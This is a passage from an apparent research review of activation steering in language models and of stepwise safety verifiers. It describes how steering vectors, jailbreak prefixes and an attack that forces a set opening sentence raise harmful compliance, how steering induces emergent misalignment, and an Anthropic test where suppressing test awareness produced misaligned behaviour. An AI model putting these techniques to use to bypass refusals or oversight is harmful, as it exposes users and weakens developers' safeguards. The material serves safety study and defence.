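Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences of the individual training pairs. When it is low, the differences partly cancel when averaged. For example, the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), which is less than half as long as either and has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with each.

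Because of this cancellation, the steering vector was only about half as long as a typical difference in the most steerable datasets, and less than a quarter as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so the problem seems to be that the differences point in different directions, which adjusting the steering strength cannot correct.

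The other property is how well activations with the behaviour separate from those without it along the steering vector. Braun measures this with d′, the square root of twice the Fisher discriminant ratio that Park and colleagues used. If both groups follow bell curves with the same variance, a boundary halfway between their means puts about 2% of activations in the wrong group when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1. Adding the same vector to every activation cannot reliably turn one group into the other when they overlap as much as they do at a d′ of 1.

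Across the 36 datasets, those with higher values of either property had larger average effects and fewer reversals. But directional agreement is a poor guide to choosing among prompt types. Adding an instruction to the training prompts raised the agreement without making the vectors clearly better, probably because it gave every pair the same kind of contrast in wording. An operator can use these measures to decide which behaviours are worth steering, but maximising them does not necessarily improve a vector. The evidence comes from one model, one steering method and single-token answers.

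### Three situations a vector can meet

A concept can be easy to detect in a model's activations and still be impossible to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) explains this by comparing two ways of reading an answer from an intermediate layer. The simpler one, the logit lens, converts that layer's activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", the test is whether "France" gets the highest score. The other method trains a small network to correct the activation before the conversion, so it can find information that is not yet in a form the output stage can use.

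Together, the two readings distinguish three situations:

- If neither finds the answer, the layer does not yet represent the concept, and Billa expects every steering method to fail there.
- If only the trained network finds it, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. A difference in means has little effect, though a more complex method might work.
- If the logit lens finds it, a difference in means should work.

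In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens gave no correct answers for any of five kinds of question in the first 16 layers. The trained network was much more accurate there, reaching 91% at layer 5 on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". Many operators steer at the middle layer by default, which in this model is layer 13. When Billa steered at that layer to make the model answer questions about London as if they were about Paris, nothing changed. Steering at layer 22, where the logit lens gave some correct answers, made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

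The method uses logit-lens accuracy to predict both which layer to steer and which concepts will respond. For four of the five kinds of question, the layer with the highest accuracy was the best layer for steering or had nearly the same effect. For geography questions, the method selected layer 25 instead of layer 22 and achieved almost none of the possible effect. In five models, peak accuracy across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect. Results from a small model also predicted results in a larger one, consistent with the similarity Tan and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen.

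These correlations somewhat overstate how dependable the method is, because they include easily predicted concepts that the logit lens cannot find and steering does not affect. Without those concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed above 0.8 on three other models. Billa also had to give all the concepts the same format. Across the original five kinds of question, which differed in wording and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Two concepts failed for other reasons. The vector for odd and even numbers did not point towards the word "odd", and steering towards "she" barely raised that word's probability. Billa attributes the second failure to the word's starting probability of about 40%, but that leaves plenty of room for an increase.

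It is also unclear how far the method applies to refusal, which takes many tokens and is often steered from the middle layers. Billa reports that steering works at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct because the refusal direction separates the two groups of prompts almost perfectly there. But a classifier in the main experiments also separated the groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Good separation alone therefore cannot explain why refusal is different.

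### Whether concepts are directions

These failures bear on the linear representation hypothesis, which most steering methods assume. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic, whom Hewitt quotes, described two parts of it in 2024. A model represents a combination of concepts by adding their directions, and it represents a stronger or more certain concept by a larger step along the same direction. If both are true, an operator can combine vectors and adjust their strength with predictable results.

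Substantial evidence supports some version of the hypothesis. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a vector often changes behaviour in the expected way. Billa cites work from Anthropic that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in a very large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that they affect its behaviour.

Tan and colleagues point out that such successes do not prove that a model has a single direction for a concept. Any smooth function looks like a straight line over a small enough range, so a vector can work near the prompts that produced it even without such a direction. A stricter test is whether the same vector works in quite different contexts. In their own results, most vectors that worked on the original prompts also worked on altered ones, but less well and with some clear failures.

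Hewitt trained vectors that steered towards different tasks depending on their strength or on whether he added them together. They contradict both parts of Olah's account and show that a direction in a current language model does not always have a single meaning. They don't show how often this happens, because an optimiser searched a space with a very large number of directions for vectors with these properties. A vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts might never behave this way at the strengths that operators use.

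Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural. He replies that an average of activations is also an odd object, and that nobody has defined which directions count as natural. He invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply a definition that excludes his examples. This is a fair challenge to the general claim, but defenders can still make the weaker claim that some concepts are directions in some contexts, which Hewitt allows.

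The weaker claim best fits the rest of the evidence. In Braun's results, the most steerable behaviours look roughly like directions in activation space, while the least steerable ones do not.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Even after a steering vector takes effect, a model sometimes returns to its original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do ordinary things while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still on.

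The 70-billion-parameter model restarted its answer in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses and improved it in 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters restarted and improved their answers in less than 1% of steered responses. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Most of these tests used features from sparse autoencoders, but vectors computed from contrasting texts gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

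The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, apparently just from reading the text. It is harder to explain why the steered model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an equally long passage of ordinary on-topic text, with average relevance scores of 54.5 and 30.4.

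This could matter for safety because a model that returns to its original course might also undo a beneficial intervention. McKenzie and colleagues did not test that, and steering a model towards refusal differs from making it talk about body positions. The 3.8% figure includes only recoveries that the model announces in words, so it may miss gradual ones. It is also unclear whether the largest model's higher rate comes from its size, design or training. On current evidence, recovery is a much smaller source of failure than the reversals that Tan and Braun measured.

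### Internal states that no prompt produces

A steered model may be in a state that no test prompt could have put it in. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this claim. "Surjective" would mean that every steered activation matches one produced by some prompt. The paper's core argument is that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so a steering vector that moves an activation away from one point has essentially no chance of moving it exactly onto another.

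Operators compute real steering vectors from the model being steered, so the vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues show that the result still holds when the vector is a difference in means. Someone could construct a vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one token, but they would almost certainly differ at the next.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about one billion parameters or fewer. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activation matches. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. The closest prompt was usually the original one, which produced the normal answer. In another test, they filled the context with examples of the behaviour that steering had caused. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved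 similarly, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

That last result also shows the limits of the proof. A prompt can produce much the same behaviour as steering through a different internal route, so we can infer little about which outputs a user can obtain from the absence of an exact match. The proof would also apply to a vector too small to change a single word. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can come close to steered states, which matters more in practice. Their theorem also does not cover the rounding of numbers in compressed models.

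A developer who tests a model with prompts alone and then adds steering has not tested the system that users will get, so the prompts have to be run again with the steering switched on. Conversely, showing that steering can make a model behave badly does not establish that a prompt can. Mishra and colleagues mention an Anthropic test in which a Claude 4.5 model gave almost no unsafe responses until steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, after which one vector led to misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. The steering could have exposed a normally hidden tendency or created a new one. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting what attackers can do with prompts separately from what they can do with access to the activations.

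### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator who wants different behaviour can often ask for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

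| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.105 |

Trained and untrained methods differ more than fine-tuning and steering do. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it could equally be called an elaborate form of steering. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to almost 1.1 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score of the difference-in-means method hardly changed.

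Steering vectors performed better as detectors on the same benchmark. A difference in means was slightly better at recognising whether a text contained a concept than asking a language model (0.942 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This supports using vectors for detection in conditional steering.

Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Steering LLMs?* reports that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench when labelled examples guide the choice of features. This removes much of their disadvantage against other steering methods, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering matched or beat prompting on the broadest goals but fell further behind prompting as the goals became more specific.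 Prompting did about equally well at all three levels.

The best result for steering comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which bases its method on how a successful prompt changes the activations. A prompt affects some tokens much more than others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The paper's method keeps a single direction but learns how strongly to apply it at each token. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving the model a persona, but prompting remained better on IFEval, a test with more complicated instructions.

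For general control of a model's output, prompting is therefore still the sensible first choice, and a plain difference in means is a weak alternative. Steering may work better for refusal, which is a broad, simple goal. It may also suit models that follow instructions badly, such as the image models that mostly ignored a system prompt in Yang and colleagues' tests. These general benchmarks also leave out users who try to override the operator's instructions. Such users can contradict a system prompt but cannot directly remove a steering vector. Attackers can still work around one, as shown by the optimised images that partly defeated NullSteer.

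## How steering can weaken other safeguards

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still make the model less safe. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder feature for Portuguese. The model answered in Portuguese but also complied with a harmful request that it refused without steering. Checking only the language of the answers would not have revealed this problem.

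### Random and harmless directions

Korznikov and colleagues measured how common such side effects are using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, their models complied with none. They then steered with random directions and with features from a sparse autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, they set each vector's length to 75% of the average activation's length at the same layer, and for Qwen2.5-7B to 50%. At these strengths the models kept most of their general ability, and Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%.

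They tried 1,000 random vectors on every request. On average, Llama complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 3.8%. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent text as safe. When people checked 100 answers it had labelled harmful, they agreed with the label on 94. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception.

Steering Llama with 1,000 autoencoder features also gave an average of 4.6%, so a direction with a recognisable, harmless meaning was no safer than a random one. The comparison is not exact, because the random vectors were added at the middle layer and the features at layer 19. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the two at the same layer and strength, on a single request for bomb-making instructions, and found that compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the features than with random vectors.

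Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one request. The number that made it comply with at least five is 353 in the paper's text but 668 in a figure caption. The lower figure is more plausible. Among random vectors with the same average compliance, 387 made Llama comply with at least five requests. If 668 were correct, those features would have averaged fewer than seven requests each, even though the strongest made Llama comply with 25 to 35.

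The strongest feature, which made the model comply with 35 harmful requests, represents modal verbs that express possibility, such as "might". Features that worked on one category of harm often failed on others, so a developer cannot screen them with a few sample requests. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that thorough screening is impractical, which is fair for a service that lets customers choose among thousands of features. But an operator who deploys a single vector can test it on a full set of harmful requests.

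They also tried a "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface, at the default settings. When asked for a scam email, Llama produced a response that began with a statement that it would not write one, followed by the email. A judge that searches for refusal phrases could easily count such an answer as safe.

These vectors were long compared with some that operators use, such as the style vectors described earlier. Steering with autoencoder features led to compliance with the bomb-making request 1% of the time at a relative length of 75% and 0.2% of the time at 50%, so shorter vectors probably do less harm.

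### Vectors for compliance and formatting

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. The attacker in their tests could only send prompts, not control the steering.

Their compliance vector is meant to reduce needless refusals. They paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, then used principal component analysis to find the direction that separates the two. Their second vector makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. It is the average difference between the activations for 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma-7B-it, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69%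 to 81%.

The compliance and JSON vectors also made the models less safe. When Xiong and colleagues sent the 400 text requests from HarmBench without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also worked better on steered models, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, represents two more successful attacks.

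The compliance result is not very surprising, because the vector suppresses refusal by design and its training examples included no harmful requests that the model should still refuse. The JSON result is more informative because the JSON vector has nothing to do with refusal.

Xiong and colleagues explain both results by the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

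P(answer) = P(first *k* tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first *k*)

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first factor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that "Sorry", "Sure" and "The" have logits 2, 1 and 0. If steering lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 1 and raises that of "Sure" by 1, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 67% to 24% and the probability of "Sure" rises from 24% to 67%. Once the answer begins with "Sure", the model tends to go on to comply. A steering vector for JSON output could have this effect by making an opening bracket more likely than an apology.

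To test the explanation, they compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful answers. The difference was largest at the first few tokens and then settled at a lower level. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the early changes cause the harmful answers. A stronger test would be to steer only the later tokens and check whether refusals return.

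They also report that steering moves harmful prompts towards harmless ones in activation space. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3's activations, 60.8% of harmful prompts ended up on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. But on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the compliance vector reduced Llama-3's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector reduced it only to 83%. Because the two vectors moved similar shares of prompts but had such different effects on refusals, the map is weak evidence about what causes the loss of refusals.

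### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which vectors weaken refusal. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), openness and self-awareness. They tested the vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both unmodified and combined with two simple attacks. One attack forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other tells the model to begin with a set sentence.

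For harmful requests without an attack, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When an attack was added, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect, and a vector that lowered the attack success rate was not necessarily desirable. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless prompts.

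The cosine similarity between the vector and the model's refusal direction better predicted the change in attack success. For the attack that sets the first sentence, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship. In Qwen2.5-14B, vectors with a cosine similarity 0.1 lower raised attack success by about 18 points more per unit of steering strength. These correlations are strong, but they come from the setting with the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

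Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the change by removing each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector. This reduced the average effect on attack success by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, whereas it would have eliminated the effect if the overlap were the whole cause. They suggest two reasons why most of the effect remained. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case the edited vector can still overlap with the others. Later layers may also transform the edit so that it still affects the refusal direction.

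Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 features that caused the most harmful compliance had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.027, close to what one would expect of unrelated directions in such a large space. The researchers concluded that simple overlap does not explain the loss of refusals.

The two findings are partly compatible. Vectors for human traits can point noticeably towards or away from refusal, while random directions and most autoencoder features hardly do, so overlap with refusal can explain only the trait vectors' effects. The strong correlations come from tests with a jailbreak, which Korznikov and colleagues did not use. Li and colleagues' results also suggest another cause, since most of the effect remained after they removed the overlap.

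The cause remains unclear. The harmless features in *The Rogue Scalpel* mostly made the model comply with a few scattered kinds of request, whereas a feature that weakened refusal in general should work on many. This suggests that strong steering disturbs how the model processes particular requests. One could test this by steering with one of these features and measuring whether activations in later layers move along the refusal direction.

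### Precise on ordinary tests, weaker under attack

Operators have good reason to reduce over-refusal, and steering can do it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested the specificity of such steering, meaning whether it changes only the intended behaviour. They checked whether the steered model kept its fluency and general ability, still refused ordinary harmful requests, and still refused those requests when a jailbreak preceded them. For the last test, they combined 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 prompts.

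They compared five steering methods on four models. To protect refusal, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of behaviour the vector should promote. The table shows the results for a difference in means. The harmless prompts, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play, resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
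|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On the first two measures, the steered Qwen and Gemma models do about as well as the originals or better. The harm from steering shows up only in the jailbreak test. Steering also mostly preserved general ability, but one trained vector cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

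Including refusals among the examples made little difference, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 points on jailbreaks with or without them. A more careful method, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It removes from the first direction what the two share, then removes the rest of that direction from the model's activations. Safe answers to jailbreaks generally fell less with this method, but they still fell by 9 to 25 points.

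Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests in the model's activations as well as in their wording. When they plotted the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than the same requests without one. A steering vector that makes the model more likely to answer prompts in that region would then also make it more likely to answer the disguised requests. The plot shows only the two main directions of variation, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

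The way they chose the settings may have contributed. They picked the steering strength and position that best separated harmless prompts from ordinary harmful ones, so the selection did not favour settings that resist jailbreaks. An operator could include jailbreaks when choosing settings, though Goyal and Daumé caution that the resulting settings may not resist new attacks.

### Effects on behaviour other than refusal

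Safety also includes behaviour such as not flattering users or reinforcing stereotypes. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on the others, using 17 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement and define it as

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²)

where the sum runs over the *n* datasets that steering did not target. If three scores change by 0, +4 and −8 points, entanglement is about 5.2 points. Squaring makes large changes count for more, and it also means that an accidental improvement counts as much as accidental damage.

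Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgements and for social behaviours, which include sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation. It exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached around 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It stayed below 2% for reasoning. Many other steering studies check for side effects with tests of knowledge or reasoning, so they may be testing the areas where side effects are smallest.

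The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering models away from answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. When Siu and colleagues used conditional steering for the same purpose, Llama answered more harmful requests and became far more biased. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could make another worse.

Two precautions reduced entanglement. The standard procedure rejected any vector that greatly changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which is meant to stay off on ordinary prompts, reversed much of that increase when used without the check, and usually kept the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts.

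Some of the widest side effects came from steering models to answer harmful requests. Defenders would steer towards refusal, which may have different side effects. The results for hallucination and bias are more relevant to defenders because the steering in those tests was meant to improve the model.

### Emergent misalignment from a steering vector

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause emergent misalignment, as narrow fine-tuning can. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added the average differences, multiplied by 3, to the original model's activations. In the main tests on Qwen3.5-27B, they steered four middle layers while the model processed the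 prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

The table shows how often each version gave a coherent, harmful answer to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, which are mostly unrelated to code.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
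| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The harmful answers from steered models also contained less stray code than those from fine-tuned models, which makes them more usable. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects in Qwen3.5-27B. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not, so the harm comes from what the model learned from the examples, not just from the strength of the steering.

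Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more harmful than the fine-tuning it came from, but this depends heavily on the multiplier. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, the harmful rate was 0.3% at a multiplier of 1, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. It rose to 37.4% at 2.5, dropped to 12.8% at 3 and reached zero at 5, where almost all the answers were incoherent. The rate in the main test was 23.3% at a multiplier of 3, so the rates also depend on other settings. The safest conclusion is that steering can amplify a harmful change that fine-tuning made. This would also explain the results for Llama and Gemma, where the fine-tuned models rarely gave harmful answers on this test but the steered models did so more often.

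The test requests are openly harmful, so the results mainly show a broad loss of refusal. The original research on emergent misalignment used open-ended questions, such as ones about power or society, and found that a model could give misaligned answers to them while still refusing harmful requests. The test requests here can't show whether steering has that effect too. The results fit the first-token explanation from *Steering Externalities*, since steering the prompt and three tokens of the answer was enough to weaken refusal.

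### Ways to limit the damage

One response is to choose the edit that disturbs the model least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST for this. The operator decides how closely the new activation *x* should align with the target direction. Among all activations of the original length that meet this requirement, COAST looks for the one with the lowest value of

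(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where *h* is the original activation and Σ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on ordinary text. The formula makes a change more costly if it lies along a direction in which ordinary activations tend to be large.

Suppose the target is the first entry, the activation is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the operator wants to raise the first entry to 0.6. Rotating the activation straight towards the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If changes to the second entry are penalized nine times as heavily as changes to the third, COAST instead gives about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). The second entry then changes by 0.03 instead of 0.12 and the third by 0.24 instead of 0.16, which lowers the total penalty from about 0.16 to 0.07.

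In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. At the same level of steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition did, and it added only 0.9% to 4% inference overhead.

But in these experiments Nguyen and colleagues steered models into answering harmful requests and counted a high attack success rate as a success. COAST protected the models' accuracy, not their refusals. It might even leave refusal vulnerable, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text and changing directions that matter only for them could appear to have little effect. COAST lets operators give chosen directions more weight, so they could try adding the refusal direction.

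The other response is to protect refusal directly. Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction achieves part of this, as Li and colleagues showed, but leaves at least three quarters of the effect on attack success. Xiong and colleagues obtained a better result by changing the examples. They built a mixed vector from 50 harmless prompts with helpful answers and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

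| Condition | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance vector | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| Mixed vector | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The mixed vector restored nearly all the safety that the compliance vector had removed. The model was still not robust, because the rewriting attack succeeded 73% of the time even without steering.

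This looks more encouraging than the results of Goyal and Daumé, who also included refusals among their examples and still saw large losses under jailbreaks. The difference may be that Llama-3 refused only 2% of harmless prompts before steering, so the mixed vector had little to improve and may have changed the model very little. Gemma-7B-it, which refused 18%, would be a better test of whether a vector can substantially reduce over-refusal without making jailbreaks easier.

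## Checking reasoning and actions one step at a time

A developer can also check a model's output while the model is still working, without changing its activations. A separate model or classifier, called a safety verifier, scores how safe a text or action is. The system can then correct a harmful passage before the user sees it, or block a harmful action before it happens.

### The checking loop

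Most of these methods repeat the same four operations:

1. The system divides the output into steps. Depending on the method, a step is a token, a sentence, a stage of reasoning or a single action.
2. The verifier scores the newest step, usually together with the request and everything before it.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is good enough, the system accepts the step and the model continues. Otherwise the system revises the step, rolls back to an earlier point or stops the model altogether.

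Suppose the verifier gives scores from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and the threshold is 0. A model writes one reasoning step that scores 0.6 and another that scores −0.3. The system deletes the second step and has the model try again. If the replacement scores 0.4, the model continues from there. A filter applied only to the finished answer would have had to reject all of it.

Stopping is the simplest response to a low score, but every false alarm then leaves the user without an answer. With revision, a false alarm only delays the answer, but the model must be able to produce something safer on another attempt. The right threshold also depends on the material. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that read images, has separate thresholds for requests and responses, and for text with and without images.

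Short steps allow earlier correction but give the verifier less information. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning and full responses arrive too late. In its tests, it needed fewer sentences to detect unsafe content than the other guards did.

### Judging unfinished text

Unlike a verifier of finished answers, a process reward model scores partial outputs, step by step or token by token, so it has to judge text that could still turn out to be safe or harmful. An answer that begins "To get into a locked car" may go on to recommend a locksmith or to explain how to steal the car. According to *FreoStream* (2026), not seeing the rest of the answer causes guards that check a stream of tokens to block sensitive but harmless text and to miss jailbreaks.

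Developers train such verifiers in two main ways. One is to label the earliest token at which a response becomes unsafe and teach the verifier to find it, as in the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba. In nearly 86% of cases, its first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The other is to teach the verifier to predict, from the text so far, whether the complete response will be harmful, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes. A prediction can trigger an alarm before any harmful text appears, but it can also block an answer that would have been harmless.

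A verifier for finished answers can also check partial ones, but this takes much more compute. The Qwen team tried it by resubmitting the whole response so far to the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard after every 32 new tokens. At that rate, a 3,200-token response needs 100 checks, which process 32 + 64 + … + 3,200 = 161,600 tokens in total, about 50 times the length of the response, while the streaming version processes each token once.

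Some verifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which adds further delay. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that this reasoning is mostly unnecessary for checking responses, because the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. Its guard computes a probability of harm in a single pass and can interrupt an answer as soon as that probability exceeds a threshold. The argument is plausible for chat but much weaker for agents, whose actions can look harmless out of context.

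### SafeThink: a reminder inside the reasoning trace

Training a vision-language model to reason can undo part of its safety training. Attacks from HADES succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built on it. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* that such a model can still reason safely but has become very unlikely to do so under attack. Their method, SafeThink, makes safe reasoning more likely by inserting a short phrase into the reasoning trace.

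SafeThink treats safety as a constraint to satisfy at every step:

Pr[R(z) ≥ τ] ≥ ρ

Here *z* is a possible next reasoning step, R(z) is its safety score given the request and the trace so far, τ is the threshold, and ρ is the lowest acceptable probability of a safe step. Once the constraint holds, SafeThink does not optimize the score further. Among phrases that satisfy the constraint, it favors the one that changes the model's next-step probabilities least, as measured by KL divergence.

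To test whether a threshold is enough, Ghosal and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 500 JailbreakV-28K prompts and compared the verifier's scores with GPT-4's judgement. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached 0 and then levelled off at about 90%, so requiring higher scores would have gained little. Roughly one in ten responses above the threshold was still unsafe, which matters more when a system picks the best-scoring of many candidates.

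The model proposes a reasoning step, and Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, scores the trace up to that point on a scale from −1 to 1. The system keeps the step if the score is at least 0. Otherwise, it rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" into the context and samples three candidates for the next step.

The phrase is necessary because simply trying again rarely works. If each attempt has probability *p* of being safe, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is safe is

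1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is only 18%, whereas two attempts give an 84% chance when *p* = 60%. These values of *p* are illustrative, but the experiments showed the same pattern. On HADES, the best of 20 ordinary attempts still scored below the threshold for three models, while two attempts with the phrase in place were enough to reach it.

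Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase "Wait, think safely" in advance. They drew 500 samples from JailbreakV-28K, HADES, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, showed GPT-4 the unsafe reasoning traces and asked it for corrections of one to five tokens. They then compared how often each correction led to a safe step and how much it shifted the model's output distribution, measured by KL divergence. "Wait, think safely" had the best safety score and a low KL divergence. "Wait, think again" did not bring scores up to the threshold, so explicitly mentioning safety seems to matter more than prompting the model to pause.

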